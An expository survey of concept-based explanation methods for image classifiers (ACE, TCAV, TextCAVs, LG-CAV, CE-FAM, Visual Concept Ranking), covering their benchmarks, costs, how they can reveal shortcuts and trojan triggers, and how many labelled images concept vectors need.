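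Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven extraction methods, with five concepts per class. The table shows the results for a network that recognises objects. The sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a list of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. MCD and HU-MCD let a concept span several directions.

| Method | Error in the probabilities | Same top class as the model |
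|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random concepts, for comparison | 0.883 | 1.3% |

They concluded that none of the seven was faithful. On a second task, estimating a person's age, even the sparse autoencoder was wrong by an average of 3.67 years. With more concepts, ICE and CRAFT improved only slightly or got worse.

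CRAFT's error is almost the same as that of random concepts, yet CRAFT usually leads to the right class. Part of the error may come from scale. CRAFT's importances are shares of variation, which its designers did not intend as weights in a sum, and a sum that is too small for every class gives poor probabilities even if it ranks the classes correctly. The result is a good reason not to treat these concepts as a full account of the model, but it doesn't show that the individual concepts are wrong. The benchmark also covers only the last layer, and its seven methods do not include ACE.

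Kumar and Ahuja object to tests that delete concepts, including the one Ghorbani and colleagues used on ACE, which covers parts of the image with grey. A network may behave unpredictably on such unnatural images, so the grey patches themselves could cause some of the lost accuracy.

### What is saved and what remains

Captum's zebra example needs 360 concept images for three concepts. ACE needs no concept images, only about 50 pictures of zebras, which usually have class labels already. This saves a lot of labelling, especially if an expert would otherwise have to do it.

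Someone still has to look at the clusters, because ACE doesn't name the concepts it finds. Lee and colleagues describe it as only a partial solution for this reason. There can be up to 25 clusters per class, or 2,500 for 100 classes, although the TCAV scores indicate which to look at first. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool for exploring such concepts, reduces the default to 10 per class and lets the user change it. *FastCAV* (2025) introduced a faster way to compute CAVs and showed that it works with ACE.

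Identifying a cluster takes much less time than collecting 50 examples, but it can require the same knowledge. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) applied ACE to photographs of diseased plants. Most people can recognise a jersey, but a cluster of brown patches may mean little to someone who can't tell one plant disease from another.

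### Leaving the names and labels to a language model

By 2026, researchers had automated the naming as well. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from a trained network. For each concept, they give 10 images that activate it strongly and 10 that don't to GPT-4.1, a commercial model that accepts images and text, and ask it for a short name.

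De Santis and colleagues treat a concept's name as a hypothesis, so they next have GPT-4.1 label images. GPT-4.1 receives the name, 25 reference images and a grid of 25 new images, and marks whether each new image shows the concept. It labels up to 1,000 images per concept, about half of which activate the concept. The researchers then use these labels to train a concept bottleneck model on top of the original network. Naming a concept costs about $0.02 and labelling it about $0.14, so labelling all 2,648 concepts for ImageNet costs roughly $370.

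The table compares the accuracy of the original networks with that of the new models, when about five concepts account for at least 95 per cent of each class score.

| Dataset | Concepts | Original network | New model | Best rival bottleneck tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 278 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 73 | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

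The extracted concepts preserve most of the model's accuracy and outperform those used by competing methods, most of which came from a language model's general knowledge. But accuracy is weak evidence that a concept means what its name suggests. Bottleneck models trained on random words also do much better than chance, because information about the class leaks through the supposed concepts.

The labels were often wrong. GPT-4.1 matched human labels for 293 bird attributes 69.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 74 per cent when it saw one image at a time, which would raise the cost of labelling ImageNet to about $9,250. The human labels were unreliable too, because each came from a single non-expert, so GPT-4.1's true accuracy could be higher. De Santis and colleagues expect better models to improve the labels.

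This method still requires people to adjust the autoencoder for each dataset and look through sample images to check that its concepts make sense. Somebody should also check the concepts' names, because a name alone may not show whether a model has a fault. For example, several minor concepts for ordinary moles had names related to skin tone. Relying on skin tone could be a serious fault in a skin-cancer model, but De Santis and colleagues thought GPT-4.1 had probably overinterpreted the highlighted skin around the mole.

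The new model is also a different classifier from the original, so explaining it gives only indirect evidence about faults in a network that a hospital already uses.

### Which faults can surface

Extraction works best for a shortcut that is common in the images and confined to one part of them, like the jerseys. ACE's rules for deleting clusters give a rough idea of how common it has to be. ACE keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the full set of images, or if there are more than twice as many segments as images.

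Suppose some of the 50 zebra photographs carry a watermark, and that ACE isolates it once at each of the three resolutions. If 17 photographs have the watermark, there are 51 segments and ACE keeps the cluster. With 16, there are 48 segments and ACE deletes it, even if the model relies on the watermark whenever it appears. If ACE isolates the watermark only at the finest resolution, 26 photographs must have it. These figures are optimistic, because the watermark segments must first form their own cluster, and the average cluster has 290 segments before trimming. The user can relax the rules, but will then have more meaningless clusters to inspect.

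Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE finds only concepts that appear as groups of pixels, but some shortcuts are not confined to a patch. For instance, a slight blur over the whole photograph would not form its own segment.

A trojan's trigger is even harder to find because it is normally absent from the user's images, which leaves no segment to cluster and no activation to factorise. A few images with the trigger might not be enough. ACE would probably delete their cluster, as it does with the grass beside the police van. De Santis and colleagues remove directions that are rarely active if doing so barely affects the network's overall performance, and a direction for a rare trigger would meet both conditions. CRAFT has a better chance of finding the trigger if the user has saved some of the misclassified images, because it would group them under the class the attacker chose.

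With TCAV, a user who suspects that a coloured square in the corner is a trigger can paste one onto 50 photographs and test it the same day, or describe it in words using a text-defined CAV. Neither method requires the trigger to be in the data, but the user has to think of the square first.

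## The case for defining concepts in words

Supporters of text-defined concepts argue that a user who suspects a model relies on a coloured square should be able to test this with TCAV by typing "a small red square in the corner". Some models have already learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures how such phrases relate to images, so the user should not have to supply example images. Typing a few words also lets users test unlikely ideas that would not justify collecting 50 images.

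### What a vision-language model contributes

The argument depends on vision-language models, of which CLIP is the best known. CLIP has one part that turns images into vectors and another that turns text into vectors. Training moves the vector for an image closer to the vector for its own caption and further from the vectors for other captions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity between the vector for "striped" and the vector for a photograph is an estimate of how well the word fits the photograph.

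This comparison doesn't yet give a CAV, because CLIP's vectors and the target model's activations belong to different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions. The target model usually can't process text, so turning the phrase into a vector in its activation space requires another method.

In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) used a single linear layer to connect the target model's activation space to CLIP's. They ran the same ImageNet photographs through both models and fitted the layer to predict CLIP's vector from the target model's activations. About a fifth of the ImageNet training images was roughly enough. A user can then compare the target model's representation of any image with any phrase, and new phrases need no further training. For "red food", the method ranked the class "American lobster" near the top, and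 the lobster images that matched the phrase least showed uncooked lobsters.

Text-to-Concept's similarities also predicted the attributes in a collection with 28 labelled attributes fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking). The method did badly on handwritten digits, where most networks barely beat chance. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that networks trained on ImageNet do not represent what distinguishes one digit from another. If so, no CAV for "the digit seven" could work in these networks, however the user defined it.

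These similarities show what the target model encodes, but testing what it uses to make predictions requires a direction in its own space, so the phrase's vector has to be mapped from CLIP's space to the target's. Moayeri and colleagues also tried this mapping and found it less effective than mapping from the target to CLIP, possibly because CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions than the activations of most of the networks they studied.

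### TextCAVs: translating the phrase

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, took this harder direction. (Angus Nicolson also led *Explaining Explainability*, the study with the red triangles.) They train two linear maps. The map $h$ turns a CLIP vector into activations of the target model, and $g$ turns activations into a CLIP vector. For each training image, $I_\Phi$ denotes the target model's activations and $I_\Psi$ the CLIP vector. The reconstruction loss measures how badly each map predicts one from the other:

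$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mse}} = \lVert h(I_\Psi) - I_\Phi \rVert^2 + \lVert g(I_\Phi) - I_\Psi \rVert^2$$

This loss covers images only. The target model produces no activations for a sentence, so there is nothing to compare a translated sentence with. That is awkward, because the user will later apply $h$ to text. Nicolson and colleagues therefore add a cycle loss, which sends each vector to the other space and back and measures how much it has changed. With $T_\Psi$ for the CLIP vector of a piece of text, it is

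$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \lVert h(g(I_\Phi)) - I_\Phi \rVert + \lVert g(h(I_\Psi)) - I_\Psi \rVert + \lVert g(h(T_\Psi)) - T_\Psi \rVert$$

Training uses text only in the last term. If $h$ lost the difference between "frog" and "toad", $g$ could not restore it, and the loss would rise. But a small loss doesn't prove the translation is right, since a wrong translation can also be reversible, so the method relies on the image terms to keep the two spaces properly matched.

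Once the maps are ready, the CAV for a phrase $c$ takes one line, where $\Psi(c)$ is CLIP's vector for the phrase:

$$v_c = h(\Psi(c))$$

The conceptual sensitivity is then the same directional derivative as in TCAV.

### Why the sensitivity needs no images

Nicolson and colleagues use the penultimate layer of the target model in all their experiments. Only a linear step separates this layer from the logits. If $a$ is the vector of activations, the logit of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot a + b_k$, where the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ are fixed parts of the trained model. The gradient with respect to $a$ is simply $w_k$, whatever the image, so

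$$S_{c,k} = w_k \cdot v_c$$

Suppose the layer has two activations, the weights for "zebra" are (3, −1), and $h$ translates "striped" into (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0 for any photograph, whether it shows a zebra or a teapot. A user can therefore calculate it from the model's weights and a phrase, without any pictures.

The usual TCAV score is useless here because, when all images have the same sensitivity, the fraction with a positive sensitivity can only be 0 or 1. The same is true of an ordinary CAV at this layer. Nicolson and colleagues instead rank the concepts by the size of the sensitivity. They leave earlier layers to future work, so their experiments don't include the comparison between layers that *Explaining Explainability* recommends.

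### The cost of training the maps

Only this last step needs no images. To train $h$ and $g$ for an ImageNet classifier, Nicolson and colleagues used 20 per cent of the training set, about 256,000 photographs. For a chest X-ray classifier, they used all 368,945 images in the training set of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection. None of these images needed a label for any concept under test, and the same maps can be reused for every later phrase.

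Defining concepts in words avoids a lot of image labelling when there are many concepts. Nicolson and colleagues randomly selected 5,000 sentences from the radiologists' reports in MIMIC-CXR and ranked all of them for each class. With 50 labelled X-rays per sentence, the original method would have needed 250,000 labelled images. The approach also uses existing expertise, because radiologists had written the sentences as part of their normal work.

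Not every user can benefit from this. A small clinic with its own type of scan may not have an archive of several hundred thousand images. It would also need a vision-language model that covers that type of scan. For chest X-rays, Nicolson and colleagues replaced the ordinary CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a model trained for biomedical images. An equivalent may not exist for rarer types of scan.

### Plausible rankings on ImageNet

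To get concepts for the ImageNet classifier, Nicolson and colleagues asked a language model for things commonly seen around each class, the visual parts of that class, and the broader categories it belongs to. They discarded phrases of more than two words, merged near-synonyms, and ranked the remaining concepts for a selection of classes.

The results look sensible, but this is only a check that the method isn't producing nonsense. The top ten concepts for "bullfrog" included green frog, western toad and snapping turtle, and the top ten for "bucket" included diaper pail, laundry basket and watering can. Most of these are objects that resemble the class, and someone could have compiled similar lists from a thesaurus without access to the classifier. Nobody has an independent record of what this network uses, so we can't tell from the rankings whether it recognises a bullfrog by its skin or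 by the pond.

The X-ray rankings were also mostly plausible for an ordinary classifier. More than half of the 50 highest-ranked sentences for each class related to that class. Some were odd, such as a sentence about a fractured wire in the breastbone that ranked among the top five for "no finding". Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the classifier may really use unexpected features, $h$ may translate imperfectly, or the gradients may be noisy, but they could not tell which was responsible. This uncertainty matters a great deal to someone looking for faults, because an odd ranking reveals something new about the classifier only in the first case and is a false alarm otherwise. Models with known faults allow a better test, and the team tried the method on a planted bias in chest X-rays and in a competition to find trojans.

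### LG-CAV: copying CLIP's scores

A single map used for every phrase may translate some of them badly. In *LG-CAV*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) fit a separate vector for each concept instead of translating the phrase. They find the direction in the target model's space that ranks a set of images the same way CLIP ranks them for that phrase.

For each concept, CLIP compares the phrase with a large pool of images. The researchers keep the images that match best and an equal number that match worst, about 1,000 in total, and call these the probe images. They then adjust the CAV until its cosine similarity with the target model's activations agrees with CLIP's similarity for each image. With $R$ for the set of probe images, $f(x)$ for the target model's activations, $e(x)$ for CLIP's image vector and $t_c$ for its text vector, the loss is

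$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LG-CAV}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{x \in R} \big( \cos(v_c, f(x)) - \cos(t_c, e(x)) \big)^2$$

This CAV is trained on the degree to which each image shows a concept, rather than on the usual yes-or-no labels. A photograph with faint stripes can be rated somewhat striped, and Huang and colleagues argue that this extra detail helps.

The plain method performed poorly, because similarities in CLIP and in the target model have different typical values. Huang and colleagues correct for this with Gaussian alignment. They estimate the mean and standard deviation of CLIP's scores for the concept, estimate the same two numbers for similarities between probe images in the target model, and rescale the scores:

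$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - \mu_{\text{CLIP}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}} \cdot \sigma_{\text{target}} + \mu_{\text{target}}$$

Suppose CLIP's scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while the target's similarities have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A CLIP score of 0.24 is two standard deviations above the mean, so it becomes 0.70. Without this rescaling, the CAV would have to match similarities that rarely occur in the target's space.

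Another addition, prompt ensembling, replaces the single phrase with the average of several, such as "a bright photo of" and "a cropped photo of" the concept. The last, sample reweighting, requires labelled examples of the concept. It compares each probe image with these examples in the target model's space and gives the image more weight if the similarities vary little from one example to the next.

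### The Broden test and its labelled images

Huang and colleagues tested the CAVs on 468 concepts from Broden, using nine networks trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they measured how accurately the CAV separated new images showing the concept from an equal number without it, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The table shows the accuracy for five of the networks. OA-TCAV is a variant of the original method that uses adversarial training, which alters the training data to make the task harder. It does not use a vision-language model.

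| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CAV | 68.92 | 71.34 | 72.46 | 67.44 | 65.35 |
| Text-to-Concept | 70.04 | 72.40 | 73.67 | 68.35 | 67.22 |
| OA-TCAV | 72.62 | 73.24 | 73.90 | 68.69 | 67.83 |
| LG-CAV, plain | 67.23 | 67.52 | 69.43 | 65.99 | 63.16 |
| with Gaussian alignment | 74.89 | 74.19 | 76.28 | 69.63 | 68.99 |
| with prompt ensembling as well | 76.41 | 75.63 | 78.18 | 70.25 | 69.43 |
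| with sample reweighting as well | 77.45 | 76.48 | 79.07 | 70.69 | 70.52 |

The full method beats the original CAV on every network in the table, by 8.5 percentage points on ResNet-18 and 3.3 on VGG-13, while the plain method does worse than the original on all of them. Most of the improvement comes from Gaussian alignment, which adds 7.7 points on ResNet-18, compared with 1.5 for prompt ensembling and 1.0 for sample reweighting.

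However, every version of LG-CAV in the table also had 10 positive and 10 negative labelled images for each concept. The full method used the positives to reweight the probe images, and all the versions added the ordinary classification loss, which learns directly from the 20 labels. Huang and colleagues chose 10 positives to imitate a shortage of labelled images, after finding that the quality of an ordinary CAV depends heavily on the number of images. The results therefore show that a phrase can improve a CAV when labelled images are scarce, but not how accurate the CAV would be if the user supplied only the phrase.

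The comparison also leaves some doubt about how much of the gain comes from language. OA-TCAV improved on the original by 3.7 points on ResNet-18 without any text. Text-to-Concept, which needs no concept labels by design, may provide the closest result in the table to a label-free one, and it slightly outperformed a CAV trained on 20 labelled images. But Huang and colleagues describe it as mapping CLIP's vectors into the target model's space, which its inventors had found less effective than the reverse, so a fairer version might have narrowed the gap.

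Even 77 per cent is below the range that *Explaining Explainability* considers typical. Using a newer vision-language model, EVA-CLIP, raised the figure for ResNet-18 to 79.90 per cent, so text-guided CAVs may get better as these models improve. Figures were lower for earlier layers. In an intermediate layer of ResNet-18, the full method reached 70.99 per cent and the original CAV 64.68 per cent.

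Huang and colleagues also report that the CAVs agree better with related classes. They used a language model to pair concepts with classes of similar meaning, then measured the cosine similarity between the CAV and the gradient of the class. On ResNet-18, the average rose from 0.06 to 0.25. The measure is questionable for an audit, because a CAV scores higher when it confirms what people expect. Even a perfect CAV for "striped" would score badly if the network ignored stripes when it recognised zebras.

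### What worked without labels

Huang and colleagues did run LG-CAV without labelled images in separate experiments aimed at improving the target models. They left out the classification loss and sample reweighting. For 40 ImageNet classes, they took short descriptions from Wikipedia, such as "a dog animal with dense shaggy coat and webbed feet" for the otterhound, and trained a CAV for each.

To check these CAVs, they used CLIP to choose the 50 test images that best matched each description, then counted how many were among the 100 images that the CAV ranked highest. Across the nine networks, the average was between 73 and 86 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for random directions. The CAVs had clearly learned something from the text, but CLIP was used both to train and to test them, so the test measures how well they copy CLIP. If CLIP's scores reflected the shaggy coat but not the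 webbed feet, a CAV with the same defect would still score perfectly. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls such machine-made scores "surrogate labels" because they only approximate the true labels.

Huang and colleagues then retrained the last layer of each network, giving more weight to the images that matched the description of their class. Accuracy on the 40 classes rose by up to 0.91 percentage points. For all of ImageNet, where writing 1,000 descriptions would have been laborious, they used phrases of the form "a photo of class A, not class B", where B is the class that the network most often confuses with A. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 69.76 to 70.26 per cent, and the largest gain on any network was 0.68 percentage points.

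These gains are small, and they are weak evidence that a CAV matches its phrase. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation. It could therefore treat "a tiger cat, not a tabby cat" as describing a picture of both, and the resulting CAV would not match the phrase. Even then, retraining can help if the CAV's direction happens to favour typical images of the class.

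Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, state that LG-CAV assumes labelled examples are available, while the method's designers say it needs none. The full version, which produced the best accuracy, does need them. A user who has only a phrase would get the version used for retraining, which needs no labelled examples but whose accuracy has not been measured against human labels.

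### CE-FAM: showing where the concept is

It would be easier to trust a phrase if the user could see which part of the image it matched. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) locate a concept in the image as well as measuring its importance. They attach a small network to the target model and train it on ImageNet images, without concept labels, to reproduce CLIP's image vectors. The network's inputs are the average activations from several layers, so it can use colours and textures from the early layers as well as objects from the late ones. The match between any phrase and the image is the dot product of CLIP's text vector for the phrase and the small network's output.

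CE-FAM locates the concept by finding which channels of the target model raise this match and combining their activation maps into a heatmap. It measures the concept's contribution by masking the most important channels one at a time and recording how far the class probability falls. TCAV instead measures only the effect of a tiny step along the CAV.

This could help to find the cause of an error. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to the correct class. When Kuroki and Yamasaki covered the yellow regions of the photograph, the network classified it correctly.

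The researchers tested how well CE-FAM's heatmaps located concepts on Broden, a dataset in which people had outlined many of the concepts by hand. They counted a heatmap as a hit if it scored above 0.5, on a scale where a random region scores 0 and an ideal one scores 1. On ResNet-50, CE-FAM's top-ranked heatmap was a hit for 15 per cent of the concepts in the images, averaged over four types of concept. The figures for two rival methods, which match words to single channels, were 11 and 5 per cent. When the best of four candidates was counted for each concept, CE-FAM reached 25 per cent and the better rival 20 per cent.

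The version that produced those results was trained with the list of Broden concepts but without concept labels. Without the list, the best-of-four rate fell to 21 per cent. So users can type a phrase that nobody anticipated, but the heatmap will often be in the wrong place. Kuroki and Yamasaki say that CLIP tends to respond to the most prominent things in a picture and has trouble with finer details. This could be a serious problem when looking for a small trigger in a corner. Kuroki and Yamasaki had no ground truth for the contributions, so they could judge them only by inspection.

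### Testing a whole dictionary

If testing a phrase takes almost no effort, a user doesn't have to choose a few likely ones. Janizek and colleagues tested the 20,000 most common English words and a list of dermatological terms. Their method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), examines large multimodal models, which accept images and text and answer in text. VCR replaces the logit with the log-probability that the model assigns to an answer such as "malignant".

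VCR starts with a few hundred unlabelled images, far fewer than TextCAVs needs to train its maps. A version of CLIP scores every image against every word. For each word $k$, the method then fits a linear regression from the target model's activations $A$ to the scores $y_k$:

$$\hat{w}_k = \arg\min_{w} \lVert A w - y_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The CAV is $\hat{w}_k$ scaled to length 1. The second term keeps the weights small, which is necessary because the model has thousands of activations but there are only hundreds of images. VCR averages the directional derivative over the images, repeats the whole calculation on resampled sets of images, and tests whether the average differs from zero. It applies the Bonferroni correction to the full list, so with 20,000 words, each needs a p-value below 0.0000025.

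Janizek and colleagues checked VCR on artificial images in which they controlled how useful each feature was during training. They changed each feature to measure its real effect, then compared that effect with the sensitivity VCR reported. The correlation was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features, such as red and green. The two position pairs, left or right and top or bottom, showed no significant positive correlation. A user who typed "a small red square in the corner" might therefore get a useful result for the colour but not for the position.

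Another experiment tested whether VCR can distinguish the features a model uses from those that only accompany its predictions. A feature made a label less likely in the training images but tended to appear with that label in the test images. VCR correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect in 92 per cent of 60 runs. A simpler method, which correlates CLIP's scores with the model's answers and ignores the model's activations, was correct in 18 per cent. This matters for a hospital whose photographs show, say, a ruler beside most melanomas, because the simpler method could wrongly indicate that the model relies on the ruler.

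Choosing the words was harder than the argument for text suggests. For two of the artificial pairs, the obvious names gave no significant result, so the team used "loops" and "spots" for "empty" and "filled" shapes, and "bars" and "cube" for "striped" and "solid". A user who had tried only "striped" would have concluded that the model ignored stripes. Using a dictionary offers some protection against this, since another word may fit.

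In *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024) extract CAVs automatically and then use CLIP to find the best description for each in a list of 20,000 words, so the user does not have to choose words at the start. In a trial on ten CAVs for known classes, most of the descriptions fitted, but the CAV for "frog" was labelled "mating". A name can therefore fail to match its direction whether the user starts with the words or with the model.

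VCR's most useful finding depended on someone noticing such a mismatch. Janizek and colleagues asked a multimodal model whether skin lesions were malignant, and in most of the settings they tried, "tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) significantly favoured "malignant". The images that best matched these words instead showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. When the researchers drew similar marks on artificial pictures of skin, the marks affected the predictions in the settings where VCR had implicated them. The dictionary exposed this shortcut even though it did not include "surgical ink", but identifying the shortcut required looking at the images as well as the words.

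## How many labelled images a concept vector needs

The arguments for automatic extraction and for text-defined concepts both start from the cost of labelled images. How much these methods save depends on how many images an ordinary CAV needs, and published estimates range from 4 concept examples to several hundred.

Researchers have reached such different numbers partly because they measured different things. Some redraw the examples and see whether the CAV or the TCAV score changes. Others test whether the CAV can pick out the concept in new images, which is harder. "Number of images" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the concept examples, the random examples, or all the images somebody has to look through to find the concept examples.

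### Small sets that worked

The best-known success with a small set of images is the dumbbell test in the original TCAV paper. Kim and colleagues collected 30 search-engine pictures for each concept that might matter to the class "dumbbell", and TCAV ranked "arms" highest. The result was believable because other researchers had already generated a picture that strongly activated a network's dumbbell neuron, and it showed an arm holding the weight. That picture also gave the team a good reason to test arms, which are easy to recognise. Kim and colleagues claimed only that a few pictures were enough in some cases.

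Martin's master's dissertation, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), examines how small a concept set can be. Martin trained a CAV for "striped" on 34 concept examples in a late layer of Inception-v3, then discarded 10, 20 or 30 of them at random and retrained it, 50 times for each number. Even with 4 examples left, the TCAV scores for zebras stayed within a fairly narrow range. The cosine similarity between the new CAVs and the original never fell below about 0.75.

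For "grassland", tested on lions, the lowest similarity was about 0.6 and the scores varied more. Martin suspected that grassland pictures differ more from one another. The average distance of an image's activations from the mean of its set was 75.3 for stripes, 98.8 for grassland and 107.5 for random pictures, so the grassland set was almost as scattered as a random one. A sign of disease that varies from patient to patient may well be more like grassland than stripes.

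The test makes small sets look better than they are. The 4 remaining images came from the original 34, so some similarity was guaranteed. If all 34 had been pinstripes, the smaller sets would have repeated that mistake. Martin did not recommend using 4 examples, and cites a medical study in which the CAVs for a concept became highly similar only at about 20 examples.

Another of Martin's experiments suggests that the examples don't all have to be correct. Martin added 10 or 50 random pictures to the striped ones, and the CAV changed surprisingly little when computed as a difference of means. The reason is simple. Let $\mu_C$ be the average activations of the true concept examples and $\mu_0$ the average for random images. If a fraction $p$ of the concept set consists of random images, the CAV before scaling is, on average,

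$$(1-p)\mu_C + p\mu_0 - \mu_0 = (1-p)(\mu_C - \mu_0)$$

Random labelling mistakes shorten the concept activation vector (CAV) without systematically changing its direction. When 50 random pictures are mixed in with 34 striped ones, the CAV keeps about 40 per cent of its length, and its direction becomes more vulnerable to chance. A user can therefore tolerate occasional careless labelling. But if labellers regularly mistake one diagnostic sign for another, their errors pull the CAV towards the wrong sign.

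### Recognising the concept in new images

Huang and colleagues, who designed LG-CAV, argue that CAVs need many images. In their tests on Broden, ordinary CAVs trained on few images had low accuracy in recognising their concept in new images and matched the gradient of a related class poorly. With 10 positive examples per concept, accuracy was only about 65 to 73 per cent on the nine networks they tested.

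This is compatible with the dumbbell result. A TCAV score depends on whether the CAV points to the same side as each image's gradient, so a rough direction can be enough for most images. To recognise a concept in a new photograph, the CAV must also be insensitive to other features that the training images happened to share. In addition, Huang and colleagues averaged over 468 concepts, while Martin's most successful example was a simple texture.

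A user could therefore get a believable ranking from 30 images even if the CAV often fails to recognise the concept. This is a problem in an audit because, if the score for "ruler" is low, the user can't tell whether the model ignores rulers or the CAV represents something else.

Even large collections may have few examples of a given concept. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average of about 50 images per concept for Broden, which is close to its 63,305 images divided by its 1,197 concepts. The true average may be higher because one image can show several concepts. Huang and colleagues kept only images with a single concept, which left 17,746 images for their 468 concepts, or about 38 each.

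Some studies use more. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, used 100 to 300 examples per concept but did not test whether fewer would be enough. Some of their concepts needed no hand labelling. For "red", for example, a computer can pick the 100 images with the strongest red channel.

Pfau and colleagues also found a limit that more images can't remove. They altered images to add or change a concept, such as higher contrast in a tissue slide, and recorded how the activations changed. A single direction would reproduce this change perfectly if it were the same for every image. In the four layers they examined, the best single direction reproduced 37 to 84 per cent of the change for contrast and 24 to 44 per cent for textures on clothing. Where the figure is low, the network doesn't represent the concept as one direction, so a CAV will summarise it poorly.

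### What more random examples can do

Wenkmann and Garreau have the most precise result about numbers, but it concerns random examples. They hold the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, $N$, grow. With $\beta_N$ for the CAV (before scaling) that logistic regression finds, they prove that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

As the number of random examples, $N$, grows, the CAV converges to a limit, $\beta_\infty$, and its deviations from that limit follow a normal distribution whose variance shrinks as $1/N$. Ten times as many random examples should cut the variance to a tenth. The proof makes some technical assumptions, mainly that random images lie on every side of the average concept example in activation space and that extreme activations are rare.

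The experiments fit this fairly well. For logistic regression in one layer of ResNet-50, the measured variance followed the curve $7.71/N + 0.10$. Going from 10 to 100 random examples lowers the fitted variance from 0.87 to 0.18, a reduction of about fivefold rather than tenfold because the constant 0.10 remains. For the difference of means, the constant was only 0.01 and the reduction was about ninefold. The pattern was broadly the same in models for text, for tabular data, and for images and text together.

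If most of the user's concept examples are pinstripes, $\beta_\infty$ is itself a CAV for pinstripes, however many random images the user adds. The difference of means shows this clearly. Suppose the $n$ concept examples are a random draw from all images of the concept. If $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the total variances of the activations for concept images and random images, the expected squared error of the CAV before scaling is

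$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{N}$$

The theorem covers only the second term. The table gives an invented example in which both variances are 100.

| Concept examples | Random examples | Error from concept examples | Error from random examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 50 | 500 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 500 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

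Once a user has a few hundred random images, adding 50 labelled images helps far more than adding 4,500 unlabelled ones. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed in a separate experiment that extra concept examples generally make the CAV more stable, but warned that a larger set can still represent the concept badly. Users can't determine from either experiment how many concept examples are enough, because the number depends on how varied the concept is and how small an effect they want to detect.

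### Why the score can stay unstable

The TCAV score can be unstable even when the CAV is very stable, because image sensitivities close to zero still change sign from run to run.

Let $s$ be the sensitivity of an image under the limiting CAV, and $V$ the constant that sets how much it fluctuates. By Wenkmann and Garreau's result, the sensitivity measured with $N$ random examples is approximately normal with mean $s$ and variance $V/N$. The chance that it has the wrong sign is then about

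$$\Phi\left(-|s|\sqrt{N/V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution function. With $V = 1$, this gives:

| Random examples | $s$ = 0.1 | $s$ = 0.01 | $s$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 46% | 50% |
| 900 | 0.1% | 38% | 50% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 16% | 50% |

In the last column, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, however large $N$ becomes. Few real images will have a sensitivity of exactly zero, but for an image with a sensitivity of 0.01, the sign is still unreliable with any number of random examples that people normally use.

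These images also tend to flip together because they share the same CAV. Suppose 10 of a class's 50 images are borderline. The score would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 if they flipped independently, and 0.1 if they all flipped at once.

Martin had measured the problem several years earlier. The table shows the average TCAV scores for "striped" and "zebra" over 100 runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The runs combined 10 sets of random images with 10 ways of choosing the training examples.

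| How Martin computed the CAV | Random images per set | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, as in the original code | 50 | 0.83 (0.054) | 0.48 (0.284) |
| Average of 100 such machines | 50 | 0.85 (0.021) | 0.45 (0.166) |
| Difference of means | 50 | 0.87 (0.012) | 0.56 (0.085) |
| Difference of means | 500 | 0.87 (0.010) | 0.56 (0.042) |

With the original method in the later layer, a single run could easily give 0.2 or 0.7 for the most famous example in the literature. Changing the method greatly reduced this variation. Using ten times as many random images then halved the standard deviation in the later layer but hardly changed it in the earlier one. If the variance had followed the $1/N$ rule, the standard deviation would have fallen by a factor of about three in both layers. Some of the remaining variation may come from the choice of concept examples,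 which also changed between runs.

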